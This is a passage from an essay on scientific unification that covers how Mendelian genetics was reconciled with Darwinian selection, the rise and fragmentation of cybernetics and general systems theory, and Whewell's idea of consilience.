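Darwin argued in 1859 that the members of a species differ, that some differences help them survive and reproduce, and that offspring tend to inherit these differences, which therefore become more common. He had no satisfactory theory of heredity. Like most people at the time, he thought offspring were roughly a blend of their parents.

In an 1867 review of Darwin's book, also titled *The Origin of Species*, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued that interbreeding would dilute a new trait found in a single animal before selection could spread it. Suppose that 10,000 out of a million animals survive to breed, and that one of the million has a new trait that doubles its chances. It still has only a 1 in 50 chance of surviving. If it does survive and has 100 offspring, they will be halfway between it and an ordinary animal. Their advantage is then 50%, so about 1.5 of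 them survive. The next generation has an advantage of 25%, and the one after that 12.5%. The line never has more than about 2.4 survivors among the 10,000, and they soon become indistinguishable from the rest.

Jenkin applied this argument only to rare variations in single animals. He accepted that selection could lengthen the legs of hares, because many hares in every generation have longer legs than average. But blending is a problem for common variations too, as the British statistician Ronald Fisher showed in *The Nature of Inheritance*, the first chapter of a 1930 book. Let *x* and *y* be the inherited parts of two parents' deviations from the average. Their child's deviation is then (*x* + *y*)/2. If *V* is the variance, or mean squared deviation, among the parents, and they pair at random, the variance among the children is

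¼(*V* + *V*) = ½*V*.

Under blending inheritance, random mating halves the variance each generation, so less than a thousandth of the original variance is left after ten generations. If mates resemble each other with a correlation *r*, the variance is multiplied each generation by ½(1 + *r*) instead of ½. Even with a correlation of 0.5, less than 6% would be left by then.

Selection needs variation to act on, so something would have to replace half the variation in every generation. Darwin thought that changes in living conditions did this, especially under domestication. But he had also noticed that wheat and cattle, both long domesticated, were among the most variable domestic species, although their conditions could hardly have kept changing enough to explain this. In a letter of about 1857, he speculated that fertilisation might be "a sort of mixture, and not true fusion", but he never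 developed the idea.

### Biometricians and Mendelians

Darwin's cousin Francis Galton studied heredity by measuring large numbers of people. *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding* reports his estimate that children deviate from the average height by about two-thirds as much as their parents do. If the parents' average height is 9 cm above the population's, their children will on average be 6 cm above it. The statistician Karl Pearson and the zoologist Walter Weldon extended this work, which they called biometry. They measured continuous traits and thought evolution proceeded by gradual shifts in their averages.

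Mendel, an Augustinian friar, had crossed varieties of peas and published his results in 1866. When he crossed round peas with wrinkled ones, all the offspring were round, but in the next generation about a quarter were wrinkled. He explained this by supposing that each plant has two copies of a hereditary factor (now called a gene) and passes on one at random. The gene has two versions, or alleles, and the round one is dominant, so a plant needs two wrinkled alleles to have wrinkled peas. The first generation carries the wrinkled allele unchanged, and about a quarter of the next generation inherits two copies of it.

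Few biologists noticed this work until 1900. The zoologist William Bateson then became its leading advocate in Britain. He thought the differences that mattered in evolution were often discontinuous. The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries held that new species arose by sudden mutations. The biometricians objected that most variation was continuous, unlike the difference between round and wrinkled peas.

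Shan's *Beyond Mendelism and Biometry* describes a confrontation at the 1904 British Association meeting. Bateson attacked the statistical approach in his presidential address to the zoologists. The next day, Weldon replied that it was better to describe heredity statistically than to rely on a mechanism nobody could demonstrate. Pearson proposed a three-year truce. He later complained that Bateson had refused it and held up volumes of the biometricians' journal as proof of their folly.

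Shan argues that historians should stop dividing the participants into two camps. In 1902 Udny Yule, who had worked under Pearson, wrote that Mendel's laws and the biometricians' statistical law could be parts of one theory. Weldon's former student Arthur Darbishire also came to think the approaches were compatible. Bateson and his colleague Edith Saunders pointed out in 1902 that four or five pairs of alleles could produce something close to a continuous curve.

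The main idea of the reconciliation was therefore available within two years of the rediscovery of Mendel's work. Personal hostility probably delayed its acceptance, but there was also a numerical objection, which Fisher (1918) recounts in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*. Pearson had calculated how similar relatives should be if many Mendelian genes affected a trait. He assumed complete dominance and got a parent-child correlation of ⅓, whereas measurements of height gave about ½. Yule replied in 1906 that this assumption had produced the low figure.

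### Many genes for one trait

In 1908 the mathematician G. H. Hardy and the physician Wilhelm Weinberg independently worked out what happens to Mendel's alleles in a whole population. Suppose that alleles A and a have frequencies *p* and *q*, which add up to 1. If mating is random, each individual gets two alleles drawn at random, so the three types occur in the proportions

AA : Aa : aa = *p*² : 2*pq* : *q*².

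The frequency of A in the next generation is *p*² plus half of 2*pq*, which is *p*(*p* + *q*), or *p*. Heredity alone therefore does not reduce variation. Rare alleles also persist in individuals who do not show them. If *q* is 0.01, 1 individual in 10,000 has two copies of a, but about 1 in 50 has a single copy.

Chance removes some variation, but slowly in a large population. Fisher calculated that it halves the variance in about 1.4*n* generations when *n* individuals breed. For a million individuals that takes 1.4 million generations, compared with one under blending inheritance.

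The Swedish plant breeder Herman Nilsson-Ehle found evidence that several genes can affect one trait. East (1910) reports in *A Mendelian Interpretation of Variation that is Apparently Continuous* that most of Nilsson-Ehle's crosses between red and white wheat gave the usual 3 red plants to 1 white in the second generation. One old red variety gave 63 to 1, as expected if three independent genes can each make the grain red. A plant is then white only if it has no red allele at any of the three, which has a probability of (¼)³ = 1/64. Nilsson-Ehle tested this explanation by growing offspring from 78 of the plants. Out of every 64, he expected 37 to breed true for red and others to give ratios of 63 to 1, 15 to 1 or 3 to 1. The results were close to what he expected.

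Edward East, an American geneticist, found similar evidence for two genes in yellow maize. In one case he counted 1,906 yellow kernels and 181 white ones, where a 15 to 1 ratio would give 1,956 and 131. He also explained why such traits could look like blends. With four genes, only 1 plant in 256 would match the parent that lacked the trait, and geneticists of the time seldom grew that many plants.

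This leads to a nearly continuous trait. Suppose, for example, that three genes affect height, each with two equally common alleles, and that every "plus" allele adds 2 cm. Each person has six of these alleles. There is one way to have no plus alleles, and there are 6 ways to have one, 15 to have two and 20 to have three, after which the numbers fall again.

| Plus alleles | Added height (cm) | People out of 64 | Bell curve with the same mean and variance |
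|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 14.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 20 | 20.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 12 | 1 | 1.3 |

Small effects of diet and illness would blur the seven classes into a smooth curve. But unlike blending, this scheme keeps producing variety. Two parents with one plus allele at each gene are both average in height, but their children can fall into any of the seven classes.

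### Fisher's analysis of human height

Fisher's 1918 paper extended this reasoning to any large number of genes, with effects of any size. He introduced the term "variance" because the variances of independent causes add. For example, if one cause alone would give heights a standard deviation of 3 cm and another 4 cm, together they give 5 cm, since 3² + 4² = 5².

He then divided the effect of each gene into two parts. One is additive, meaning that each copy of an allele changes the trait by the same amount. The other is the deviation from this pattern caused by dominance. Let *A* be the share of the total variance that comes from additive effects and *D* the share that comes from dominance. If people pair at random and relatives resemble each other only through their genes, the correlations are

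- parent and child: ½*A*
- two siblings: ½*A* + ¼*D*.

A parent passes on one allele from each pair, so a child gets half of the additive effects but not the effect of the pair. Siblings have a 1 in 4 chance of receiving the same pair from their parents, so they should be a little more alike than parent and child. Pearson's assumptions correspond to *A* = ⅔, which is why he got a correlation of ⅓ between parent and child.

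Fisher applied the theory to measurements that Pearson and Alice Lee had collected. He had to extend the formulas because husbands and wives also resembled each other. He could then predict the correlation between siblings from the other two correlations, assuming that all the variation was genetic:

| Trait | Husband and wife | Parent and child | Siblings, measured | Siblings, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
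| Height | 0.280 | 0.507 | 0.543 | 0.536 |
| Arm span | 0.199 | 0.454 | 0.535 | 0.496 |
| Forearm | 0.198 | 0.418 | 0.462 | 0.473 |

The predictions for height and forearm are within sampling error, but the one for arm span is off by about two standard errors. For height, Fisher attributed 62% of the variance to additive effects, 21% to dominance and 17% to the tendency of tall people to marry each other. This left nothing for the environment, and he thought it very unlikely that causes other than heredity accounted for as much as 5%.

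That conclusion was too strong. Siblings usually grow up together, so a shared upbringing could make them more alike, and Fisher's method would count that similarity as dominance. When he estimated the genetic share of the variance instead of assuming it was 100%, he got 103%, 116% and 96% for the three traits, two of which are impossible. Fisher was also a eugenicist and stressed the practical importance of heredity's predominant influence. *Evidence of Inbreeding Depression on Human Height* (2012) puts the genetic share at 80–90% within a population at any one time. It adds that better nutrition and healthcare probably helped make recent generations taller.

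The theory also disagreed with measurements of first cousins. Fisher predicted a correlation between 0.18 and 0.24 for height, depending on how people choose their partners. A study by Ethel Elderton found an average of 0.27 across various traits, even after an adjustment. Fisher doubted the data because cousins should not be more alike than uncle and nephew.

Still, these problems mostly concern the exact percentages. The synthesis needed only the result that many Mendelian genes would together produce roughly the correlations the biometricians had measured. Fisher thus turned Pearson's numbers from an objection to Mendel's theory into evidence for it. The gene was now a bridging concept, because the rules that explained the ratios of traits in peas also implied how similar two brothers should be.

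### Selection and chance

If heredity preserves variation, selection has time to act. Suppose that each copy of allele A multiplies an individual's expected number of offspring by 1 + *s*. In one generation, the frequency of A then changes by

Δ*p* = *sp*(1 − *p*)/(1 + *sp*).

The change is fastest at intermediate frequencies and stops when *p* is 0 or 1, because no variation is left. With an advantage of 1%, the allele takes about 920 generations to go from a frequency of 1% to 99%. Such an advantage would be very hard to detect in an experiment, but 920 generations is a short time in the history of most species.

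Jenkin had considered whether descendants might keep a new trait at full strength. He agreed that, if so, they would soon replace the old species, but he thought this contrary to ordinary experience and little different from creation. But he was right that a single new variant will probably disappear by chance. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* credits Fisher with showing that this holds even for favourable mutations in very large populations. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane later calculated that a mutation with a small advantage *s* has about a 2*s* chance of becoming established, or 2% when the advantage is 1%.

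Haldane also applied the theory to observed changes. In industrial parts of England, a dark form of the peppered moth had risen from about 1% to about 99% of the moths in roughly fifty years. Haldane calculated in 1924 that dark moths must have left about 50% more offspring than light ones, a far larger advantage than the small ones Fisher usually had in mind.

Sewall Wright, an American geneticist, disagreed with Fisher about the role of chance in evolution. Fisher thought of a species as one large population in which selection slowly improves each gene according to its average effect. Wright thought species often consist of small, partly isolated groups. By Fisher's own formula, chance halves the variance in a group of 50 breeding individuals in about 70 generations.

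Wright also emphasised that a gene's effect depends on the other genes an individual has. A species may have a good combination of genes but be unable to reach a better one by selection, because every small step towards it is harmful. In 1932 he compared this to being stuck on a low peak in a landscape with higher ones. Random change in a small group's gene frequencies, known as genetic drift, might carry the group across a valley. Selection could then take it up a higher peak, and migrants could spread the new combination.

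Fisher and Wright agreed on most of the mathematics, so their dispute was largely about the size of breeding groups and how strongly genes interact. It was hard to settle because few people had measured either in nature. In the late 1960s Motoo Kimura argued that drift causes most changes in DNA sequences. This makes drift more important than Fisher thought, but it doesn't show that drift helps species reach better adaptations, as Wright proposed.

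### From equations to wild populations

Many field biologists could not follow these papers, and the equations did not explain how one species becomes two. Theodosius Dobzhansky was well placed to help because he had studied insects in the Soviet Union before joining Thomas Hunt Morgan's fruit-fly laboratory in the United States, where researchers had located genes on chromosomes (work that the philosophers Lindley Darden and Nancy Maull later used as an example of theories that connect fields). His *Genetics and the Origin of Species* (1937) explained the mathematical results in ordinary language. He and his colleagues also found a great deal of genetic variation in wild flies. In some Californian populations, the frequencies of chromosome arrangements rose and fell with the seasons.

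Other biologists extended the theory to their own subjects:

- Ernst Mayr, who classified birds, argued in 1942 that a species is a group of populations that can interbreed with each other but not with other groups. A population cut off by a sea or mountain range may accumulate enough genetic differences to become a new species.
- The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued in 1944 that the fossil record did not require an inner drive or any other special mechanism. Fossils could show that the theory was compatible with the history of life, but they could seldom test it directly, because nobody can breed extinct animals.
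- The botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins dealt with plants in 1950. Plants often hybridise, and some double their number of chromosomes. A plant that does this may be unable to produce fertile offspring with its parent species, so a new species can appear almost at once.

Julian Huxley gave the movement its name in *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942).

Embryology remained largely outside the synthesis. Gavin de Beer had argued in 1930 that changes in the timing of development could produce large changes in adult animals, but his argument had little influence on it. *Darwin, Darwinism, and the Creativity of Natural Selection* traces part of the difficulty to old disputes, since many nineteenth-century biologists had treated evolution as a kind of development on a larger scale. The mathematics also made embryology easy to leave out. Fisher represented a gene by its effect on height, and a geneticist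 can use that number without knowing how the gene makes anyone taller. This simplification made heredity much easier to join with selection, but left the origin of new organs and body forms poorly explained.

### What the biologists unified

The historian William Provine suggested that "constriction" was a better word than "synthesis". In his view, biologists mainly agreed on which proposed causes of evolution were unnecessary, such as the inheritance of acquired traits and built-in tendencies to evolve in a certain direction.

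Fisher gave a quantitative reason for dropping some of them. Under blending inheritance, almost every individual must be a mutant, so anything that influences mutations could steer evolution. Under Mendelian inheritance, mutations can be thousands of times rarer. Fisher put the rate of a particular mutation in fruit flies at no more than about 1 in 100,000 individuals. At that rate, mutation alone would need about 100,000 generations to make an important change, and even a tiny disadvantage would prevent that change. So at least part of the constriction followed from the new theory of heredity, although the argument leaves open whether mutation influences which changes selection can act on.

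The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the synthesis "hardened". Dobzhansky and Simpson gave drift a substantial role in their early books, but by the 1950s they emphasised adaptation by selection much more. Gould thought the evidence did not fully justify the change. If he was right, the synthesis began as an agreement about which causes were possible and later became a stronger claim about which were important.

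Smocovitis (1992), in *Unifying Biology*, treats the synthesis as the building of a discipline. American biologists had tried between 1889 and 1923 to unite their societies and had largely given up. In 1929 the British biologist Joseph Woodger complained that biology was splitting into branches with no general principle to connect them. Philosophers were then campaigning for the unity of science, and biologists wanted a science as rigorous as physics without becoming a branch of it. Evolution, now mathematical and experimental, gave them a central subject. In 1957 Simpson opened a textbook by declaring that there was "a unified science of life".

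This account helps explain why biologists wanted a synthesis and why they celebrated it as the unification of all biology, but not why Mendel's rules gave roughly the right correlations for height. The claim to have unified biology was exaggerated, since the synthesis included little about embryos. It seems more accurate to say that biologists unified heredity with selection, then showed that much of what they knew about species and fossils was consistent with the result.

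### The extended evolutionary synthesis

Since the 2010s, some biologists have called for an extended evolutionary synthesis. In *From natural theology to the extended synthesis*, Prosdocimi, Garbin and Dondero (2026) are sympathetic to the proposal and describe several processes they think the original synthesis neglected. Parents can sometimes pass on epigenetic changes, such as chemical marks on DNA that affect how genes work without altering their sequence. Organisms with the same genes can develop differently in different surroundings, and many organisms also change their surroundings, as beavers do. Organisms can also gain traits from microbes. Some bean bugs, for example, resist a pesticide because they pick up a soil bacterium that breaks it down.

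A more direct challenge is to the idea that mutations are random. *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age* (2025), a sociological study of the movement, describes a proposal that epigenetic responses to the environment could change the shape of DNA and make some genes more likely to mutate. But this would not by itself replace selection as the explanation of adaptation, because the mutations in those genes would not necessarily be more likely to benefit the organism.

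Critics reply that the existing theory can accommodate the new findings. *Evolving a Field* (2026) describes the synthesis as "ongoing" and says that disagreement among its founders probably helped it develop. On this view, the core of the synthesis is a set of predictive models that include inheritance, population size, fitness and migration, and biologists can add new processes to them. Prosdocimi and colleagues acknowledge that critics fault the extended synthesis for lacking formal models and predictions of its own.

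The dispute partly depends on how long the newly emphasised effects last. If half the epigenetic marks disappeared in each generation, fewer than one in a thousand would survive for ten generations, much as variation would shrink under blending inheritance. Such marks could help individuals cope with a temporary change but could hardly support long-term adaptation unless something kept renewing them. More stable marks would behave more like alleles. The bean bugs differ because they get their bacteria from the soil, not from their parents. A biologist could treat the bacteria as part of the environment and the bugs' ability to acquire them as an ordinary inherited trait.

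In *Why we don't want another "Synthesis"*, Stoltzfus (2017) criticises how both sides use the word. He argues that the original synthesis was a specific theory that evidence could refute. It held that evolution consists of smooth, adaptive shifts in the frequencies of many alleles with small effects, and that new mutations are not directly involved. If "synthesis" now means any theory compatible with population genetics, few findings could contradict it. Some defenders of the current framework also accept that it has not yet fully integrated developmental biology and large-scale evolution.

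## Cybernetics and general systems theory: unifications that broke apart

Cybernetics began in the United States in the 1940s as an attempt at a single theory of control and communication in machines, animals and societies. General systems theory, which became an organised movement in the 1950s, sought laws that would hold for systems of any kind. Both attracted eminent scientists, and parts of their work are still used, but neither became the general science its founders wanted.

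### Feedback, homeostasis and information

Feedback is the use of a system's output to adjust its input, and engineers had exact mathematics for it by the 1930s. Suppose that an amplifier multiplies its input by *G*, and that a second circuit subtracts *H* times the output from what goes in. Then

output = *G* × (input − *H* × output),

and solving for the output gives

output / input = *G*/(1 + *GH*).

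With *G* = 10,000 and *H* = 0.01, the overall gain is 10,000/101, or 99.0. If the amplifier wears out and *G* falls to 5,000, the overall gain is 5,000/51, or 98.0, so feedback has limited the effect of a 50% loss in *G* to a 1% loss in overall gain.

The same formula describes a reflex that controls body temperature. Suppose that, without the reflex, each extra watt of heat loss would eventually cool a cow by 0.025 °C (*G*), and that the reflex makes her body produce an extra 360 watts for each degree she cools (*H*). A cold wind that removes an extra 200 watts would cool her by 5 °C without the reflex, but by only 0.025/(1 + 9) × 200 = 0.5 °C with it. The physiologist Walter Cannon used the term "homeostasis" for this ability to keep internal conditions nearly constant.

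The third concept was information. The American mathematicians Norbert Wiener and Claude Shannon both measured it by how much uncertainty a message removes. If the possible messages have probabilities *p*, the average information in bits is

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

A fair coin toss gives 1 bit, and a toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives 0.47 bits. The formula has the same form as the one for entropy in physics. According to a history quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), this resemblance convinced many researchers that information could connect the physical, biological and social sciences.

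### Wiener and the Macy conferences

During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as a process that reduces the gap between the present state and an intended one. In 1943 he, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth applied this idea to both machines and animals. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, calls this the founding move of the field, since engineers had known about feedback for decades but had not generalised it that widely.

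The Macy Foundation, a medical charity, then paid for ten conferences between 1946 and 1953. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them, and participants included the mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) complained that work on control and communication had no common terminology or even a name, and he coined "cybernetics" from the Greek word for steersman. The conferences soon adopted the name.

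### Ashby's law and the good regulator theorem

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who published his law of requisite variety in 1956, came closest to giving cybernetics general laws. Suppose a regulator has *r* possible responses to *d* possible disturbances, and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then there must be at least *d*/*r* different outcomes. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, the regulator must use the same response for at least 4 disturbances, which lead to at least 4 different outcomes.

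This is a result about counting, so no experiment could refute it. But it assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes, which can be false. A thick wall, for example, keeps a house warm in many kinds of weather without responding to any of them.

Conant and Ashby (1970) went further in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, where they considered a system whose states occur with fixed probabilities. The system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome, and the best regulators are those that minimize the entropy of the outcomes.

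A regulator is not optimal if its responses in the same state lead to different outcomes, because it could lower the entropy by shifting towards whichever outcome is more common overall. All the responses that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so a designer can keep one and discard the rest. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state, which Conant and Ashby counted as a model of the system.

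That is a very weak sense of "model", since a rule that assigns the same response to every state also qualifies. The sense of "good" is weak too, because a regulator that held a room at a steady −10 °C would be perfect by this standard. Conant and Ashby admitted that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are needlessly complex. They still concluded that the brain must model its environment.

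*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the 1970 proof does not establish the claim in its paper's title, and proves a different result. If an agent can keep itself and its surroundings within acceptable limits indefinitely, an observer can always interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment that the agent updates consistently. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on how the observer chooses to describe the agent. This explains how simple robots can perform tasks with no apparent model. The stronger claim that regulation requires an internal model is still accepted, for example in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which credits even a thermostat with one.

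### General systems theory

The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy arrived at a similar ambition by studying organisms as open systems, which exchange matter and energy with their surroundings. In his best-known equation, an animal of length *L* grows at the rate

d*L*/d*t* = *k*(*L*ₘₐₓ − *L*).

Bertalanffy used the term equifinality for systems that approach the same final state from different starting points. For example, an animal might grow so that the gap between its size and a maximum of 100 cm halves every year. If it starts at 20 cm, it reaches 60, 80 and 90 cm in successive years. If it starts at 60 cm, it reaches 80, 90 and 95. Bertalanffy thought that open systems could show equifinality without any mechanism that compares the present state with a target, so he regarded feedback as only one kind of self-regulation.

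He also noticed that the same equations recur in unrelated subjects. Exponential growth, for example, describes both a colony of bacteria and money at compound interest. He hoped that a general theory could collect such laws and derive them from the nature of systems in general. He made this case most fully in *General System Theory* (1968).

The economist Kenneth Boulding was more cautious. In a 1956 essay he ranked systems in nine levels, from static frameworks and clockworks through thermostats, cells, plants and animals to people and societies. He thought adequate theories reached only to about the fourth level, the cell. Bertalanffy, Boulding and others planned a society in 1954, and it started work over the next two years as the Society for General Systems Research. It is now called the International Society for the Systems Sciences.

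An equation that recurs in different subjects can save mathematical work, but it connects them only loosely. For example, exponential growth can describe both bacteria and compound interest, but we can't learn how fast bacteria divide by studying interest rates.

### The critics

Shannon was among the first to object, writing in "The Bandwagon" (1956) that information theory was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics and other social sciences. Noll's *Claude E. Shannon* quotes him as saying it had been "sold, if not oversold". Shannon's measure ignores what a message means, which suits telephone engineering but leaves out much of what interests psychologists. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, judged that most papers on information theory up to 1950 had nothing to do with Shannon's work.

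Two books attacked systems thinking more broadly. In *On Systems Analysis* (1976), David Berlinski argued that systems theorists often borrowed mathematical notation without getting any results from it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notebook entry *Cybernetics* (1996), considers some of Berlinski's criticisms good and others merely caustic. In *The Rise of Systems Theory* (1978), the sociologist Robert Lilienfeld argued that the movement was largely an ideology, built on untested analogies and attractive to experts who hoped to manage society. Untested analogies are a serious weakness in a theory, but its appeal to would-be managers is not evidence that it is false.

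### Tremor and the pupil reflex

Much of this criticism is that cyberneticians shared a vocabulary but not a law. We can test this with one of Wiener's claims. Suppose you reach for a pencil and your nervous system corrects each error after a short delay, but moves your hand too far. If each correction is 1.5 times the error, an error of 8 cm becomes 4 cm on the other side, then 2 cm back on the first side, then 1 cm. If each correction is 2.25 times the error, the error still changes sides but grows to 10 cm, then 12.5 cm, then nearly 16 cm, and the hand swings wider and wider.

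Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot like this when they try to pick something up. He immediately named purpose tremor, which often follows injury to the cerebellum. The match was a real success because they had not adjusted the theory to fit the disease. Wiener also drew on ship steering, where a single feedback loop can fail but adding a second makes the ship stable. He argued that voluntary movement likewise needs the support of postural reflexes.

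These predictions are only qualitative, however. If the error reverses after each delay, a full swing takes two delays. With a delay of 0.15 seconds, the hand would shake about three times a second, which is roughly right for purpose tremor. But if the hand moves at a speed proportional to the error, a full swing takes four delays and the rate drops to 1.7 per second. Physiologists must measure the loop in the body before the formula can give a reliable number.

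The American neurologist Lawrence Stark did this for the pupil in the late 1950s. The pupil narrows in bright light and so admits less of it, which makes the reflex a feedback loop. Stark found that the loop gain was about 0.16, too low for oscillation. His measurements implied that with a much higher gain, the loop would oscillate about once a second. He then raised the gain by aiming a thin beam at the edge of the pupil, so that a slight contraction blocked nearly all the light, and the pupil oscillated at about that rate.

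The charge is therefore too strong for physiology, where engineers' mathematics gave a prediction about the eye that could have failed. But it did not unify fields the way energy conservation did. Joule's constant has the same value in friction, engines and electric circuits, so a measurement in one field could contradict a measurement in another. *G* and *H* have different values in every system, so Stark's figure of 0.16 gave engineers no information about amplifiers. Fisher's mathematics did more to unify Mendel's and Darwin's theories because both were about the same inherited traits.

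The analogy can also mislead. Conant and Ashby pointed out that if ice-cold air blows past a cow, the temperature in her brain rises without falling first, because sensors in her skin detect the cold and her body responds before any error occurs. The reflex in the formula is real but acts mainly as a reserve.

The charge is strongest for societies, where nobody had a way to measure *G* and *H* comparable to Stark's. The sociologist Talcott Parsons drew on cybernetics without any such measurement. In *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), Steve Heims, a physicist who became the conferences' historian, recalls finding much of the participants' social science unconvincing.

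### Explanations of the break-up

The most important reason these unifications broke apart is probably that they lacked results one field could use to correct another. *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) describes how people interested in the brain and people interested in computer programs parted ways at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth. The first group valued work that explained thinking and the second valued useful machines, so neither needed the other's findings to judge its own.

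Umpleby, a former president of the American Society for Cybernetics, suggests that the movement may never have been unified. Its members stayed in their home disciplines and did not agree on fundamentals. The meaning of "cybernetics" also varied by country. According to the Cybernetics Society, it covered computing and operational research in the Soviet Union, but for years Americans used it only for the engineering of feedback systems.

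*How to Be Universal* (Bowker, 1993) examines the rhetoric cyberneticians used to support their claim to a universal science. Bowker's analysis helps explain how the movement could expand so quickly without much agreement. *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), by the historian Ronald Kline, also emphasises disunity. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises Kline as saying that cybernetics faded as its leaders died and a less sympathetic generation took over, while artificial intelligence replaced it within computer science.

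Another explanation for the break-up is lost funding. Heinz von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, the leading American centre for cybernetics, lost government funding in the early 1970s under the Mansfield Amendment, which ended support for research without a military purpose. Other university programmes closed when their founders retired. But Mead had already said in 1968 that "the whole thing fragmented", so the loss of funds cannot have started the break-up. Money was not enough to produce a unified theory either. The Soviet government funded cybernetics generously because some officials hoped for a theory that would help them run a planned economy, but they never got one.

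*An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) gives a different reason, a shortage of experimental data. This is plausible for the brain, which researchers in the 1940s could barely observe in action. But when neuroscientists got better data, they used it to improve neuroscience rather than to build a general science of control.

Other fields also absorbed the useful parts. Engineers kept feedback and filtering, communication engineers kept information theory, and computer scientists and psychologists took up the idea of the mind as an information processor. *Issues in Science and Technology* attributes the survival of information theory to its narrowness, since Shannon left definite equations while Wiener mostly left a research programme. Absorption is compatible with the first explanation, since other fields could easily take parts that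 worked without the rest.

### Whether absorption counts as success

Some defenders think a science that dissolves into successful specialities has done its job. By 1961, when the second edition of his book came out, Wiener feared that his ideas would seem "trite and commonplace". Shalizi's example is *Spikes*, a book on how neurons encode information. He thinks it would once have been a masterpiece of biological cybernetics but is now simply good neuroscience.

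Pickering offers a different defence in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010). He argues that the leading British cyberneticians were interested in how a brain or machine copes with a world it cannot fully know, and that they explored this by building things. Ashby's homeostat, for example, consisted of four linked devices that changed their own settings at random until the whole system became stable. On this view, the lack of a unified theory matters less. This defence fits the cyberneticians who built robots better than it fits Ashby, whose theoretical work plainly aimed at general laws.

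The evidence that these ideas were absorbed is mixed. Umpleby complains that researchers rediscover them, which would be unnecessary if they were common knowledge. He also complains that complexity researchers at the Santa Fe Institute rarely cite cybernetics. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* does acknowledge the debt, and presents complex-systems research as a revival of Wiener's project. In 2021 Shalizi added that he had been too optimistic in assuming that people already understood feedback wherever it was useful.

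Cybernetics also deserves only part of the credit for the specialities. Maxwell had analysed engine governors in 1868, as Wiener acknowledged, and telephone engineers had built feedback amplifiers before the war. Cybernetics added an exchange of ideas between fields, and some of that continues. Control theorists took up Conant and Ashby's claim in the 1970s as the "internal model principle", and it still influences cognitive science. But "model" means different things in these fields, and Virgo and colleagues had to choose one meaning before they could prove their own version of the claim.

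## What philosophers say unification is and whether it is evidence of truth

Philosophers have tried to define unification and to decide whether a theory is more likely to be true because it unifies findings. The answer to the second question depends partly on the definition. By some definitions, cybernetics was a great success at unification.

### Whewell's consilience

In *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History*, Whewell used the term colligation for binding facts together with a concept that observation alone does not provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* gives Kepler's work on Mars as an example. Tycho Brahe had recorded the planet's positions, but Kepler was the first to see that they lay on an ellipse.

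Several hypotheses might colligate the same class of facts. Consilience is a stricter test, because the hypothesis must also explain a different class of facts without any adjustment. Thomas Young, for instance, calculated the wavelength of light from the colours of thin films and got nearly the same value from the fringes at the edges of shadows. The rival particle theory of light needed a new assumption for almost every new class of facts. Its supporters gave the particles "fits" of easy reflection to explain thin films and "sides" to explain polarisation. Whewell thought false theories typically grow in this way, and he knew of no consilient hypothesis that had turned out to be false.

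In *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century*, Coko (2023) objects that even Whewell's favourite examples, Newton's gravitation and the wave theory of light, are not strictly true by modern standards. John Stuart Mill had objected more generally that another hypothesis might explain the same facts equally well. Whewell compared a successful theory to the key to a cipher, which also makes sense of the parts of the message nobody has read yet. Mill replied that someone could have written the message to have two meanings. Coko suspects that Whewell's confidence ultimately came from theology, since Whewell believed God had given human minds ideas that fit the world.

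A weaker version of Whewell's claim is easier to defend, namely that consilience may be good evidence that a theory connects the right facts, even if parts of the theory are false. Newton's theory gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, but the connection it revealed between orbits and tides survives in Einstein's theory of gravitation. Russell's theory of stellar evolution is a harder case, because the physics of gases gave him roughly the right density for the hottest stars, but he was wrong about how stars age. Whewell could have answered that the match was too rough to count, since he required a hypothesis to represent the new facts exactly.

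### Kelvin's vortex atom

William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, proposed an elegant but false unification in physics, in which atoms were vortex rings in a frictionless fluid that fills all space. *The Vortex Atom* (Kragh, 2002) traces the idea to a theorem Helmholtz published in 1858, which says that a vortex ring in such a fluid can never break up or disappear. Thomson thought that atoms might be such rings after the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait showed him some smoke rings in January 1867.

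Such rings would be permanent, as atoms seemed to be. Different elements could correspond to different knots (PBS, *Beautiful Losers*), and the rings' vibrations might produce spectra. Thomson suggested that sodium, which has a pair of bright yellow lines in its spectrum, might consist of two linked rings. Maxwell admired the theory because it assumed only matter and motion.

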